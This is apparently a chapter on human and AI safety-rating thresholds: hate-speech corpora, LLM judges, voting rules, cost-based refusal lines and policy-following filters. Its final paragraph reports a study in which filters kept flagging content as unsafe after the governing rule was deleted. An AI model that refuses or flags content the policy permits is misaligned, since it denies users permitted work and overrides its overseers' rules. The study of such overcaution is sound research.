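The models in the previous section mostly give each rater a single threshold that covers every kind of harm. Suppose Ivy and Jon label three sexual responses, s1 to s3, and three hateful ones, h1 to h3. Within each kind, they agree that harm increases from the first response to the third.

| Rater | s1 | s2 | s3 | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
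| Ivy | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Jon | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |

Ivy's and Jon's labels are nested within each kind of harm, with Ivy stricter on the sexual responses and Jon stricter on the hateful ones. On its own, each kind of harm shows a threshold disagreement. But in the combined list, s2 and h2 form a crossing pair, which looks like a disagreement about how to weigh sexual content against hate speech.

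A model with one threshold per rater misses this pattern. Ivy and Jon each flag three of the six responses, so the model would give them the same threshold and treat their two disagreements as noise. Which of them seems stricter also depends on the mix of responses. If 80% of a batch were sexual, the rest were hateful, and each level of harm were equally common, Ivy would flag 60% of the batch and Jon 40%. If 80% were hateful and the rest sexual, these figures would be reversed.

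### Two thresholds or a different ordering?

We can extend the flagging rule by adding a shift for each kind of harm. Rater *r* flags response *i*, which belongs to kind *c*, with probability

σ(θᵢ − τᵣ − *d*ᵣ꜀),

where *d*ᵣ꜀ is positive if the rater is more lenient about that kind than about others. We can read this formula in two ways. Grouped as θᵢ − (τᵣ + *d*ᵣ꜀), it describes a rater whose threshold changes with the kind of harm. Grouped as (θᵢ − *d*ᵣ꜀) − τᵣ, it describes a rater with one threshold who sees less harm in that kind of response. The probabilities are identical, so labels alone can't tell us which description is right.

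Comparisons between kinds of harm can show whether a rater has more than one threshold. If Ivy says s2 is more harmful than h2, one threshold is enough to explain her labels. If Jon says the opposite, he and Ivy order the two responses differently. But if Ivy says h2 is more harmful, she must have two thresholds, because she flags s2 but not h2. She might think an assistant shouldn't produce even mild sexual content but should be able to discuss prejudice. We would need several such pairs to rule out a mistake. Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so most preference data probably contain few of these pairs.

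This also limits what a crossing pair proves. It rules out a shared ordering only if each rater applies one threshold to everything.

Raters can be strict about one kind of content and lenient about another. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked people to rate how toxic several kinds of social media posts were. More conservative raters were less likely than others to call anti-Black posts toxic, but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Whether these raters look strict or lenient overall depends on which posts a project includes.

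### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a data set that suits this question well because it has many raters, overlapping batches and several questions about each comment. 11,143 people in the United States rated its 50,070 comments, which came from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) explain how they built it in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. Less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so they used early classifiers to choose comments from across the whole range, from supportive to genocidal. Each person rated 26 comments. Twenty were new comments, each rated by four people, and six came from a small reference set that linked all the raters. Every batch covered a wide range of hatefulness.

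Raters answered up to ten questions about each comment. The table gives each question's difficulty, meaning how hateful a comment must be before raters tend to give a high answer.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| How negative is the comment? | −2.62 |
| How disrespectful is it towards the group? | −2.26 |
| Does it attack or defend the group? | −1.10 |
| Does it insult the group? | −0.94 |
| Does it present the group as inferior or superior? | −0.51 |
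| Does it dehumanize the group? | 0.61 |
| Does it humiliate the group? | 0.63 |
| Is it hate speech? | 0.86 |
| Does it call for violence against the group? | 2.22 |
| Does it call for killing many of the group's members? | 3.11 |

The many-facet Rasch model from the previous section estimates a score for each comment and one threshold for each rater, which applies to all ten questions. Suppose a comment has a score of 1, and treat each question as yes-or-no for simplicity. A rater with a threshold of 0 would call the comment insulting 87% of the time and a call for violence 23% of the time. For a rater with a threshold of 1, those figures would be 72% and 10%. If the second rater were more lenient than the first about insults but stricter about violence, the model could not represent that.

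People's thresholds clearly differ. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the raters, which means the real spread of thresholds is about four times the typical error in estimating one. Agreement on the original answers was correspondingly low, and the corpus paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for every question. Kennedy and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, because a strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers to the same question. But they need each rater to be consistent, so that the threshold is "a strong summary measure of their individual style of rating".

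The team dropped 3,524 of the 11,143 raters before estimating the final scale, partly to ensure this consistency. Some had missed obvious target groups or rushed through the task. But the team also removed people with extreme thresholds, so the remaining raters look more alike than the full group did. It also removed people whose answers varied much more than the model predicts. A careful rater with several thresholds could fail this check, for example by being very strict about comments on religion and very lenient about comments on gender. The remaining data are therefore biased towards showing that one threshold is enough.

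The ten questions also give more detail than a single label. The share of raters who called a comment hate speech correlated at only 0.60 with the comment's score on the full scale. Some of that weakness must come from most comments having only four raters, which limited the share to a few values. But even with many raters, nearly everyone might call both a crude insult and a death threat hate speech, although the two are far apart on the scale.

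### Comments about a rater's own group

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested whether raters' thresholds depend on whom a comment is about. They estimated two thresholds for each of 4,276 Black or White raters, one from comments about Black people and one from comments about White people, and kept question difficulty the same for both.

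The median Black rater's threshold was 0.35 points lower for comments about Black people. This means that the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high as for an equally hateful comment about White people. For the median White rater the ratio was 0.97, so there was hardly any difference. (Sachdeva and colleagues call a low threshold high "sensitivity", which is different from the sensitivity *a*ᵣ in the previous section.)

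The shift is fairly small. If two comments have the same score, the median Black rater would rate the one about Black people as more hateful about 59% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 49% for the median White rater. A shift this size would change the order of close cases but seldom put a mild comment above a threat.

The figure of 0.97 doesn't show that White raters hold comments about both groups to the same standard, because the comments' scores also come from the raters. If everyone were a bit stricter about comments on one group, the model could give those comments higher scores. More than 80% of the people who rated the corpus identified as White, so the scores largely reflect their standards, and we would expect the typical White rater to look neutral. The gap between Black and White raters is better evidence than either figure alone.

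Individual raters varied much more than the group medians, and many people in each group leaned the opposite way from their group. Much of this variation is probably noise, because the data include only 7,333 ratings of comments about White people, fewer than two per rater. When the researchers tested each rater separately, most of the shifts weren't statistically significant, but two comments are too few to show whether someone has a second threshold.

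Pooling raters by group makes better use of the data. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore fitted a model with 64 terms, one for each combination of eight racial groups of raters and the same eight groups as targets. In most groups, raters judged comments about their own group to be more hateful. The effect was clearest for White and Black raters. It was also significant for Asian and Middle Eastern raters, but their *p*-values of about 0.02 are weak evidence when testing eight groups. Latinx raters showed no significant effect, although they supplied plenty of ratings.

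Characteristics other than race also mattered. Liberals, non-religious people, women and queer people were relatively stricter about comments on Black people than conservatives, Christians, men and straight people were. Income and education made no significant difference. These other characteristics were only weakly correlated with being Black, so the differences in strictness don't seem to be a side effect of race.

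The team's view of such differences changed. In 2020, Kennedy and colleagues wrote that if some raters judged sexist comments more harshly, the model could identify this bias and correct for it. In 2022, Sachdeva and colleagues avoided the word "bias", because there is no agreed right answer, and suggested that White raters should learn from the groups that hate speech usually targets. The data can't settle which view is right, because they show that the groups' thresholds differ but not which group's threshold is better.

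The gap between groups of raters also seems to depend on the question. On one abusive comment about a Black woman, Black raters gave higher ratings than White raters for disrespect, insult, humiliation and hate speech, but about the same rating for violence. On a remark that women don't need to be funny, women gave higher ratings than men for disrespect, insult and humiliation, but both groups agreed it wasn't violent or hate speech. A single threshold per rater can explain part of this, since nobody is close to calling the second remark violent. But asking only whether that remark was hate speech would have missed the disagreement between women and men.

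### Nine AI models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol put the corpus's questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the older Llama 3.3 70B. The models rated 5,990 comments. The researchers estimated one set of scores from the models' answers, and its rank correlation with the scores from human raters was 0.916. That is close to the highest value we could expect, because the human scores contain some error and even a perfect rater would correlate with them at only about 0.97.

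As a group, the nine models clearly order these comments much as people do. But the correlation is for all nine pooled together, so any one model may order them less like people do. The comments also ranged from friendly to genocidal, which makes a high correlation easier to get than if they had all been borderline.

On the scale anchored to the 70 reference comments, all nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. The table gives eight of these thresholds, on a scale where the median person seems to be close to 0. It also gives the thresholds when the models saw one question at a time.

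| Model | All questions together | One question at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | −0.40 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | −1.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | −0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | −0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | −0.67 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest threshold, below −1.1. If the median person would say yes to a question half the time, GPT-5.4 would say yes 54% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B more than 75%.

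Averaging the nine models wouldn't solve this, because they are all stricter than the median person, with an average threshold of about −0.55. A panel of models can still look very reliable, because the models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten questions. On whether a comment was hate speech, for instance, alpha was 0.861 among the models and 0.662 among people.

In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, closer to the median person's. The correlation was 0.52, so capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that stronger models may make finer distinctions, but that companies may also have changed the later stages of training. Models from the same company often had quite different thresholds.

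#### Different thresholds for different questions

The researchers then let each model's threshold vary by question, which gave 90 terms for nine models and ten questions. A term of zero would mean that the model's general threshold also fits that question. Thirty of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. Even at the loosest significance level the paper marks (*p* < 0.1), chance alone would produce only about nine.

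All nine models were more likely to answer yes to "Is it hate speech?" than their general thresholds predict. They were mostly less likely than predicted to say that a comment dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. We could therefore call the models too strict or too lenient, depending on which question we asked.

Two comments illustrate the difference. One swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people said it dehumanized its target, compared with two of the nine models. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with one of the nine models. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that the models take the severe questions more literally than people do. By contrast, the models seem to call a comment hate speech whenever negative language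 appears near a group's name, which the researchers think may come from safety training.

The models also used some of the answer scales inconsistently. Each step from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" should require more hatefulness than the last, but the estimated steps for dehumanization, violence and genocide were out of order. Agreement among the models about violence was still fairly high, with an alpha of 0.758, so measuring agreement wouldn't have revealed the problem.

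#### Different thresholds for different targets

Next, the researchers let each model's threshold depend on which of 14 groups a comment was about. Of the resulting 126 terms, 82 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The researchers had 5,990 comments for this test and only 70 for the test of questions, so they could detect much smaller shifts here. The result therefore doesn't mean that the group a comment is about matters more than the question.

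All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims, and most did for comments about Jewish people. Thresholds were generally higher for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to have higher thresholds and the less capable ones lower thresholds.

Suppose people score two comments as equally hateful, one about Muslims and one about gay people. The models would tend to rate the comment about Muslims as more hateful. This is the same pattern as with Ivy and Jon. The models may rank the comments within each group much as people do and still weigh the groups differently.

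The human scores aren't a neutral standard either. A model could look lenient about comments on gay people because it has a higher threshold for them, or because the corpus's raters had a lower one. Only about 15% of those raters said they weren't straight, so the scores mostly reflect how straight people judge such comments.

#### Reversing the questions

The models usually read about sentiment first and genocide near the end. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, most models became more lenient. The four models with a significant change were also the least capable of the nine by the index the researchers used: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, MiniMax M2.5 and Grok 4.1.

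Reversing the order divided the odds of a more hateful answer by 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and by 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. Where GPT-OSS 120B had been equally likely to say yes or no, it would now say yes 35% of the time. Its threshold would rise from −0.76 to about −0.15, removing most of its difference from the median person. Asking MiniMax M2.5 one question at a time had the opposite effect, lowering its threshold by 0.63.

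A model's threshold is therefore partly a property of the prompt. The same may be true of people, but the researchers reversed the questions only for the models. Everyone in the original project used the same questionnaire, though, while a team that uses a model can change the prompt without noticing that the model now flags more or less.

### What a high correlation leaves out

Two raters who rank responses in the same order can still flag very different numbers of them, as Ana and Ben do. So a correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings is not enough to justify replacing the human raters, though researchers often rely on it.

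*Annotation Alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4, then a leading model, with the people who rated the DICES conversations. GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with the average rating than the typical person's did. This was good evidence that GPT-4 ordered the conversations sensibly, although a single person's ratings are noisy and therefore easy to beat. The correlation didn't show whether GPT-4 would call as many conversations unsafe as people would.

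*MME-Safety* (2026), a more recent benchmark for models that handle both images and text, used GPT-4o to score the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 10. The researchers were worried about bias in absolute scores, so they converted them into comparisons between responses before checking them against human judgment. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.853. This supports using the scores to rank responses, but a 6 from GPT-4o could still correspond to a 4 or an 8 from a person, because the comparisons leave out the scores' absolute level.

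Models don't always rank harms as people do, and their agreement with people varies by type of harm. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), models that judged safety agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time overall. Every model fell below 60% on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. The models seem to have been comparing responses, because the study contrasts these figures with higher ones for absolute scoring. If so, different thresholds shouldn't explain the low agreement, though self-harm may have produced more close cases.

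Models can also be more lenient than people, as Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*. Pairs of students judged responses from three small language models to 984 prompts chosen to provoke harmful output. They marked a response 0 if it wasn't harmful and otherwise ranked it against the other two. Depending on the small model, the students found 49% to 61% of responses harmful. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B all found fewer harmful, and the smallest gap was 5 percentage points (56% against the students' 61%).

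Part of that difference was in how the raters ranked the responses. On a measure of ranking similarity where 1 means identical, the large models scored 0.70 to 0.79 with one another but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B gave its worst rating to a response that only described the setting of a robbery, while the other raters were more concerned about practical details such as how to approach the victim.

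The two studies used different models and different instructions, so we can't attribute the reversal to the material alone. Still, Llama 3.1 70B was more lenient than students about AI responses, while the closely related Llama 3.3 70B was the strictest of the nine models on hate speech. Atil and colleagues' task is also more relevant to safety ratings, because their raters judged text written by an AI system.

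A team that wants to use a model as a rater should compare its flags with people's separately for each kind of harm. Adding one constant to all of the model's scores could correct its average strictness, but it would not fix a model that is too strict about comments on one group and too lenient about comments on another. The model's overall flag rate could match people's while both problems remained. Correcting each group separately also requires data for each group. A team with 280 anchor items and 14 target groups has only 20 anchors per group.

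### Thresholds that change over time

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who rated one batch in one sitting. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the median sitting lasted 49 minutes, so we can't tell from it whether the same person would apply the same threshold a month later.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, found that a person's threshold can move even within an experiment. They showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each dot was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces and when they decided whether research proposals were unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. With the dots, warning people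 about the change and paying them to be consistent didn't prevent the effect.

Safety raters may face similar conditions, because clearly harmful responses become rarer as a company improves its assistant. In the hypothetical example below, mild, borderline and severe responses have harm scores of 0, 2 and 4.

| | Severe | Borderline | Mild | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3 | 23% |
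| After, with the same threshold | 5% | 20% | 75% | 3 | 13% |
| After, with a lower threshold | 5% | 20% | 75% | 2 | 23% |

The assistant produces a quarter as many severe responses as before, but if the raters' threshold falls by one point, the share they flag stays at 23%. Someone who looked only at the flags would conclude that the assistant had not improved. A change in the threshold alone would not affect pairwise comparisons, so they could help show whether raters had changed their threshold or had started to see the responses differently.

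The effect can also reverse. In visual searches, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans, people usually miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, produced both results with the same coloured dots. When blue dots were rare, people called more ambiguous dots blue if they got no feedback, and fewer if they were told after every answer whether they were right. How a safety project supervises its raters could therefore determine whether they become stricter or more lenient as harmful responses become rarer.

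These were short laboratory tasks, and a rater with a written policy and months of practice may be more stable than someone judging dots. But the effect could matter for data sets that oversample harmful material. The Measuring Hate Speech raters saw far more hate speech than they would in an ordinary feed. If Levari and colleagues' effect applies to them, they would judge comments in an ordinary feed more strictly than their estimated thresholds suggest.

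A project can check for drift by showing raters some of the same borderline responses every few months. Adding many severe responses would make harmful content common again, which could undo the shift the project is trying to measure.

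## Setting one unsafe line for many raters

An assistant either gives a response or withholds it, so a developer whose raters have different thresholds has to choose one line. Most teams take a vote, and the number of votes they require determines how strict the line is.

### How a vote picks a threshold

Suppose five noise-free raters rank ten responses identically, from response 1, the least harmful, to response 10, the most harmful. One rater flags responses 2 and up as unsafe, two start at response 3, one starts at 5 and one at 8. All five would still agree on which response is more harmful in each of the 45 possible pairs.

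| Flags required | Lowest response that counts as unsafe | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any single flag) | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 (majority) | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 8 | 3 |

When an odd number of raters share an ordering, a majority vote always produces the same labels as the rater with the median threshold. With 2*m* + 1 raters ordered by threshold, *m* are stricter than the median rater and *m* are more lenient. If the median rater flags a response, the *m* stricter raters flag it too, which makes at least *m* + 1 flags, a majority. If the median rater passes it, the *m* more lenient raters also pass it, which leaves at most *m* flags. Economists call this the median voter theorem. The same argument shows that a rule requiring *k* flags produces the same labels as the *k*th strictest rater.

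How far the other raters are from the middle one doesn't affect the majority vote. If the most lenient of the five stopped flagging anything, the majority would still flag eight responses. Averaging is more sensitive to individual raters. The average starting point is 4.2, so an averaged line would flag responses 5 to 10. By pretending to flag everything, the strictest rater could lower the average to 4 and add response 4.

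The median result assumes that every rater judges every response. In the first release of BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues gave each answer to only one worker. If they had drawn that worker at random from our five raters, response 4 would have been labeled unsafe 60% of the time, or 70% with a majority vote of three randomly drawn raters. The labels would look noisy even though each rater is consistent.

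### When raters order harms differently

If raters don't rank harms in the same order, there may be no group ranking on which to set an unsafe line. For example, Kay, Leo and Mia each rank a demeaning joke, some burglary advice and a dangerous diet plan.

| Rater | Least harmful | Middle | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay | joke | burglary advice | diet plan |
| Leo | burglary advice | diet plan | joke |
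| Mia | diet plan | joke | burglary advice |

Two of the three raters think the burglary advice is worse than the joke, two think the diet plan is worse than the burglary advice, and two think the joke is worse than the diet plan. These majorities form a cycle, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the comparisons would give all three responses the same score, although no rater thinks they are equally harmful.

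Voting on labels avoids the cycle but can produce results nobody wants. If each rater flags only the response they consider worst, every response gets one flag and the majority blocks nothing. If each rater flags their worst two, every response gets two flags and the majority blocks all three.

A majority vote on which responses are unsafe can also contradict a majority vote on which of two responses is worse. Suppose Kay flags both the joke and the burglary advice, Leo flags only the joke, and Mia flags neither. The majority then blocks the joke and allows the burglary advice, even though Kay and Mia both think the advice is worse. A team that finds many such cases needs to decide how to weigh different kinds of harm before it debates how strict to be.

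### Weighing missed harm against wrongful refusal

One way to choose a line is to ask what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a response is harmful, *M* the cost of letting a harmful response through, and *F* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Allowing the response has an expected cost of *pM*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Refusing is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

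*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*).

The cut-off is 1/6, or about 0.167, if a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) applied this rule to 142,658 online comments, using the share of raters who called a comment toxic as *p*. It also let the system send a comment to a human reviewer, at half the penalty for a wrongful removal. With misses penalized five times as heavily as wrongful removals, review is worthwhile when both 5*p* and 1 − *p* exceed 0.5, which means when between 10% and 50% of raters flag the comment. If a comment splits the raters evenly, reviewing it is no better than removing it.

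We can also use the rule to work out when each way of voting makes sense. Among our five raters, one flag is 20% of the vote, so acting on any single flag makes sense if a miss is more than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Requiring unanimity makes sense if a wrongful refusal is at least four times as bad as a miss. A majority vote makes sense if the two errors are roughly equally bad, but probably few teams have checked whether they are.

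But the share of raters who flag a response is not the probability that it is harmful. Our five raters agree exactly on how harmful response 4 is, yet only 60% of them flag it. Yadav acknowledges that an even split can reflect contested values rather than a 50% chance of error, and deliberately does not specify the costs.

The formula works better when raters are unsure about a fact, such as whether a set of instructions would work. If everyone knows how harmful a response is, the team still has to compare the damage it would do with the benefit lost by refusing it, and raters with different thresholds may disagree about that comparison. Asking them to estimate both the damage and the lost benefit at least makes them state what they disagree about.

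A team that takes *p* from a model must also check that the model's probabilities are accurate. When the classifier that Yadav audited gave a comment a 97% probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic.

### Giving more weight to the people most affected

A majority of raters may be lenient about abuse that is never aimed at them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer decide whose judgments count. The developer fills a jury's twelve seats by characteristics such as gender, race or politics, and a model predicts how individual raters with those characteristics would rate a new comment. The system averages the twelve predictions, repeats this for 100 juries with the same composition, and takes the median of the 100 averages.

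The researchers used the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected in 2021. Their model predicted an individual's rating on the 0-to-4 scale with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that made one prediction for everybody. A version given only a rater's groups had an error of 0.81. So group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest came from information about individual raters.

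The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups. Its error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. Some of the original gap may have come from different thresholds, since Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting a constant for each person made individual predictions much more accurate.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, and could analyse 16 of their choices. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data would imply, and they reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. On the comments with reversed decisions, pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

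I would not attribute all those reversals to the choice of jurors. The comparison changed the model as well as the jury, and the jury model predicted average ratings better even for the original mix of raters (an error of 0.27 versus 0.41). Running the jury model with the original mix and then with each moderator's jury would isolate the effect of the jurors.

The strongest reason for this approach is that people who are often targets of abuse may recognise harm that others miss. The approach also makes the choice of raters visible, so outsiders can object to it. The developer can change the jury to suit the subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women. The unsafe line can then differ for each kind of harm, which would be impossible with a single threshold per rater.

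But group membership is only a rough guide to what a person thinks. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites findings that people's moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, but adds that this information is costly to collect. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could exclude a relevant group, that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions, and that storing raters' sexual orientation or politics puts their privacy at risk.

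The unsafe line also depends on how the jury combines its judgments. If we replace our most lenient rater with one who starts flagging at response 2, the majority line stays at 3, but the average starting point falls from 4.2 to 3, so an averaged line would flag eight responses instead of six. Jury learning averages toxicity ratings, so changing one juror can affect its decisions even if the median juror stays the same. Averaging also hides the individual thresholds the model has learned, as with the HateXplain classifier that had an output for each worker.

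### Different lines for different users

A developer may not need the same line everywhere. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the platform X allows labelled adult content while some Reddit communities restrict it. Their filter scores each prompt or response from 0 to 100 for severity and flags it at 20 or above under a strict setting, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. Users who rank harms alike but want different levels of caution could all use the same scores.

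The researchers also built a test set in which half the items are benign and the other half are divided equally among four levels of severity. The strict setting should therefore flag 50% of the items, the moderate one 37.5% and the loose one 25%. Existing filters performed poorly when the setting changed. The researchers measured this with F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe content a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 19.2% between the strict and loose settings, even after the researchers had tuned its cut-off for each.

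Some of that fall may come from a change in the share of test items that are unsafe, which affects F1 even when the filter performs the same. If a filter catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, its F1 is 0.90 when half the items are unsafe and 0.82 when a quarter are. This effect could explain GPT-5's drop of just over 8%, but Qwen3Guard's fall is too large for it to explain fully. A safe-or-unsafe filter's score also measures confidence that an item is unsafe rather than severity, so with a higher cut-off it may stop flagging severe, subtle violations as well as mild, obvious ones.

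FlexGuard's scores may still reflect where earlier raters drew the line between safe and unsafe. A language model graded the training data for severity, and the researchers then moved each grade into a range that matched the original safe-or-unsafe label. If those ranges don't overlap, a response the earlier raters called safe can never get a higher severity grade than one they called unsafe. A rater like Cleo, who disagrees with them about which harms are worse, then could not get the filter she wants by changing the cut-off.

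Separate lines are easiest to defend when the user bears the risk. An adult who chooses to read crude jokes mostly affects themselves, but a lenient setting for burglary advice puts other people at risk who had no say in it. Somebody must still limit how lenient a user's line can be.

### Writing the line down

The alternative is to choose a policy and ask every rater to apply it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation, as opposed to descriptive annotation, which asks raters for their own views. They mainly advise choosing one or the other, because data that mixes personal views with loosely applied rules doesn't describe a population or implement a policy.

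They compared the two approaches by giving three groups of 20 people the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The short definition didn't help, and people given it disagreed about much the same posts as people giving their own views. The detailed guidelines clearly helped, but we can't tell how from agreement alone. They may have moved everyone to a similar threshold, changed how people ranked the posts, or reduced careless answers. People can also apply a rule they think is wrong, so the 93.72% is weak evidence of whether their views changed.

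People can read a written policy, test it on cases and challenge it. When two raters apply the same policy differently, their disagreement also helps with checking quality, because it reveals either a mistake or a gap in the wording. But writing a policy takes a lot of work (Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021), and someone still has to decide whose view it contains. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying vague wording often involves a moral choice. For example, a rule against offensive language leaves open whether a teacher may quote a slur, and either answer changes what counts as unsafe.

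Raters also keep using their own judgment. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people who rate AI images for safety, describes earlier research in which moderators and users raised ethical and political concerns that the formal guidelines didn't cover. A team can use such comments to improve its policy if it keeps them instead of treating them as errors.

### Whose line did BeaverTails use?

When Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails in 2023, they first had workers decide whether an answer was safe and rank it against others in one step. Workers and researchers disagreed about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like, especially about factual errors and topics such as gun control. The researchers rejected every batch for the first two weeks, and much of the ranking data was unusable.

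The researchers then split the task into two steps. Workers labelled each answer using the 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers, keeping safe ones above unsafe ones. Over two months, agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers credit much of this rise to the new procedure, which on its own raised agreement by about 15%. But the workers also gained experience and had frequent contact with the research team, and under the final terms a batch passed only if at least 90% of a sample matched the researchers' judgments.

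The guidelines contained many decisions about what counted as unsafe. Workers had to mark a strong negative opinion about Trump supporters as unsafe, but a false account of what happened on 6 January 2021 as safe, because the error didn't concern safety, law or morality. Other people could reasonably decide both cases differently.

For the labels, the evidence suggests that this replaced the workers' thresholds with the researchers' rather than removing the workers' disagreement. If each worker matched the researchers 90% of the time and made mistakes independently, two workers would agree with each other 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The reported figure is 81.68%, about what we would expect if the workers had learned to apply the researchers' line with occasional mistakes, although many easy cases could produce similar numbers.

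The workers agreed on only 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. By the same calculation, each would match a common ranking about 73% of the time. The procedure therefore seems to have produced fairly consistent judgments of what is unsafe but less consistent rankings of harm. Some of those comparisons must have been close, though.

Workers could object to labels they thought were wrong, but the research team reviewed those cases and made the corrections. The researchers admitted that requiring full agreement could introduce more of their own bias, and that their workers had similar cultural backgrounds. Nobody seems to have asked the workers where they would have set the line between safe and unsafe.

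The project also built this line into a model. Its cost model gives each response a score *C*, where a higher score means more harm, and training minimises the average of

−log σ(*C*(worse) − *C*(better))

over comparisons, plus the average of

−log σ(*s* × *C*)

over labelled responses, where *s* is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The comparison term leaves the zero open, as usual, but the label term pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Zero therefore becomes the labelled line. The model put 95.62% of test responses on the correct side of zero but predicted only 74.37% of the comparisons.

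### Rubrics and changing policies

Recent projects give language models much more specific instructions. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate rubric for each prompt in DiagSafe, a safety test from the Chinese company Tencent. A typical rubric lists four or five harmful things a response might do, with exemptions such as explaining a concept or describing the law. A response is unsafe if it does any of them and no exemption applies. The rubric scores usefulness separately, so a judge doesn't have to weigh it against harm.

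With the rubrics, the best AI judge matched human labels on 95.34% of 236 responses. With a general safety instruction, it matched 87.29%, a difference of 19 responses. It matched 86.86% when given the detailed policy for the relevant category but no rubric for the prompt. So a policy seems to help an AI judge more once someone has worked out how it applies to that prompt. Different AI judges also agreed with one another more closely when they used the rubrics, with kappas of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 with the general instruction.

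With rubrics, whoever writes them chooses the line. Here, one language model drafted category policies from 204 public safety provisions, experts revised the policies, and another model wrote the rubrics from them. Experts then checked 252 rubrics and approved 251. But they might also have approved slightly stricter or more lenient ones, so their approval shows that they found the lines acceptable, not that they would have chosen them.

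A label that follows from a policy should change when the policy does. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this with 265 images and 2,000 image-policy combinations, where an image can be acceptable under one policy but not another. It reports that existing filters often fail to adapt. *SingGuard* (2026) trains a filter on examples relabelled after someone narrows a rule, adds an exemption or extends a ban. *AdaGuard* (2026) does something similar for AI agents, changing a policy's permissions, thresholds or exceptions while keeping the agent's actions the same.

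*LPG* (2026) tests whether a model follows the policy or its own line. It takes cases that break a rule, deletes only that rule, and checks whether the model now calls them safe. The small general model Qwen3-4B called them safe 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised filter, did so only 36% of the time and otherwise still called the content unsafe, even though the policy now allowed it.

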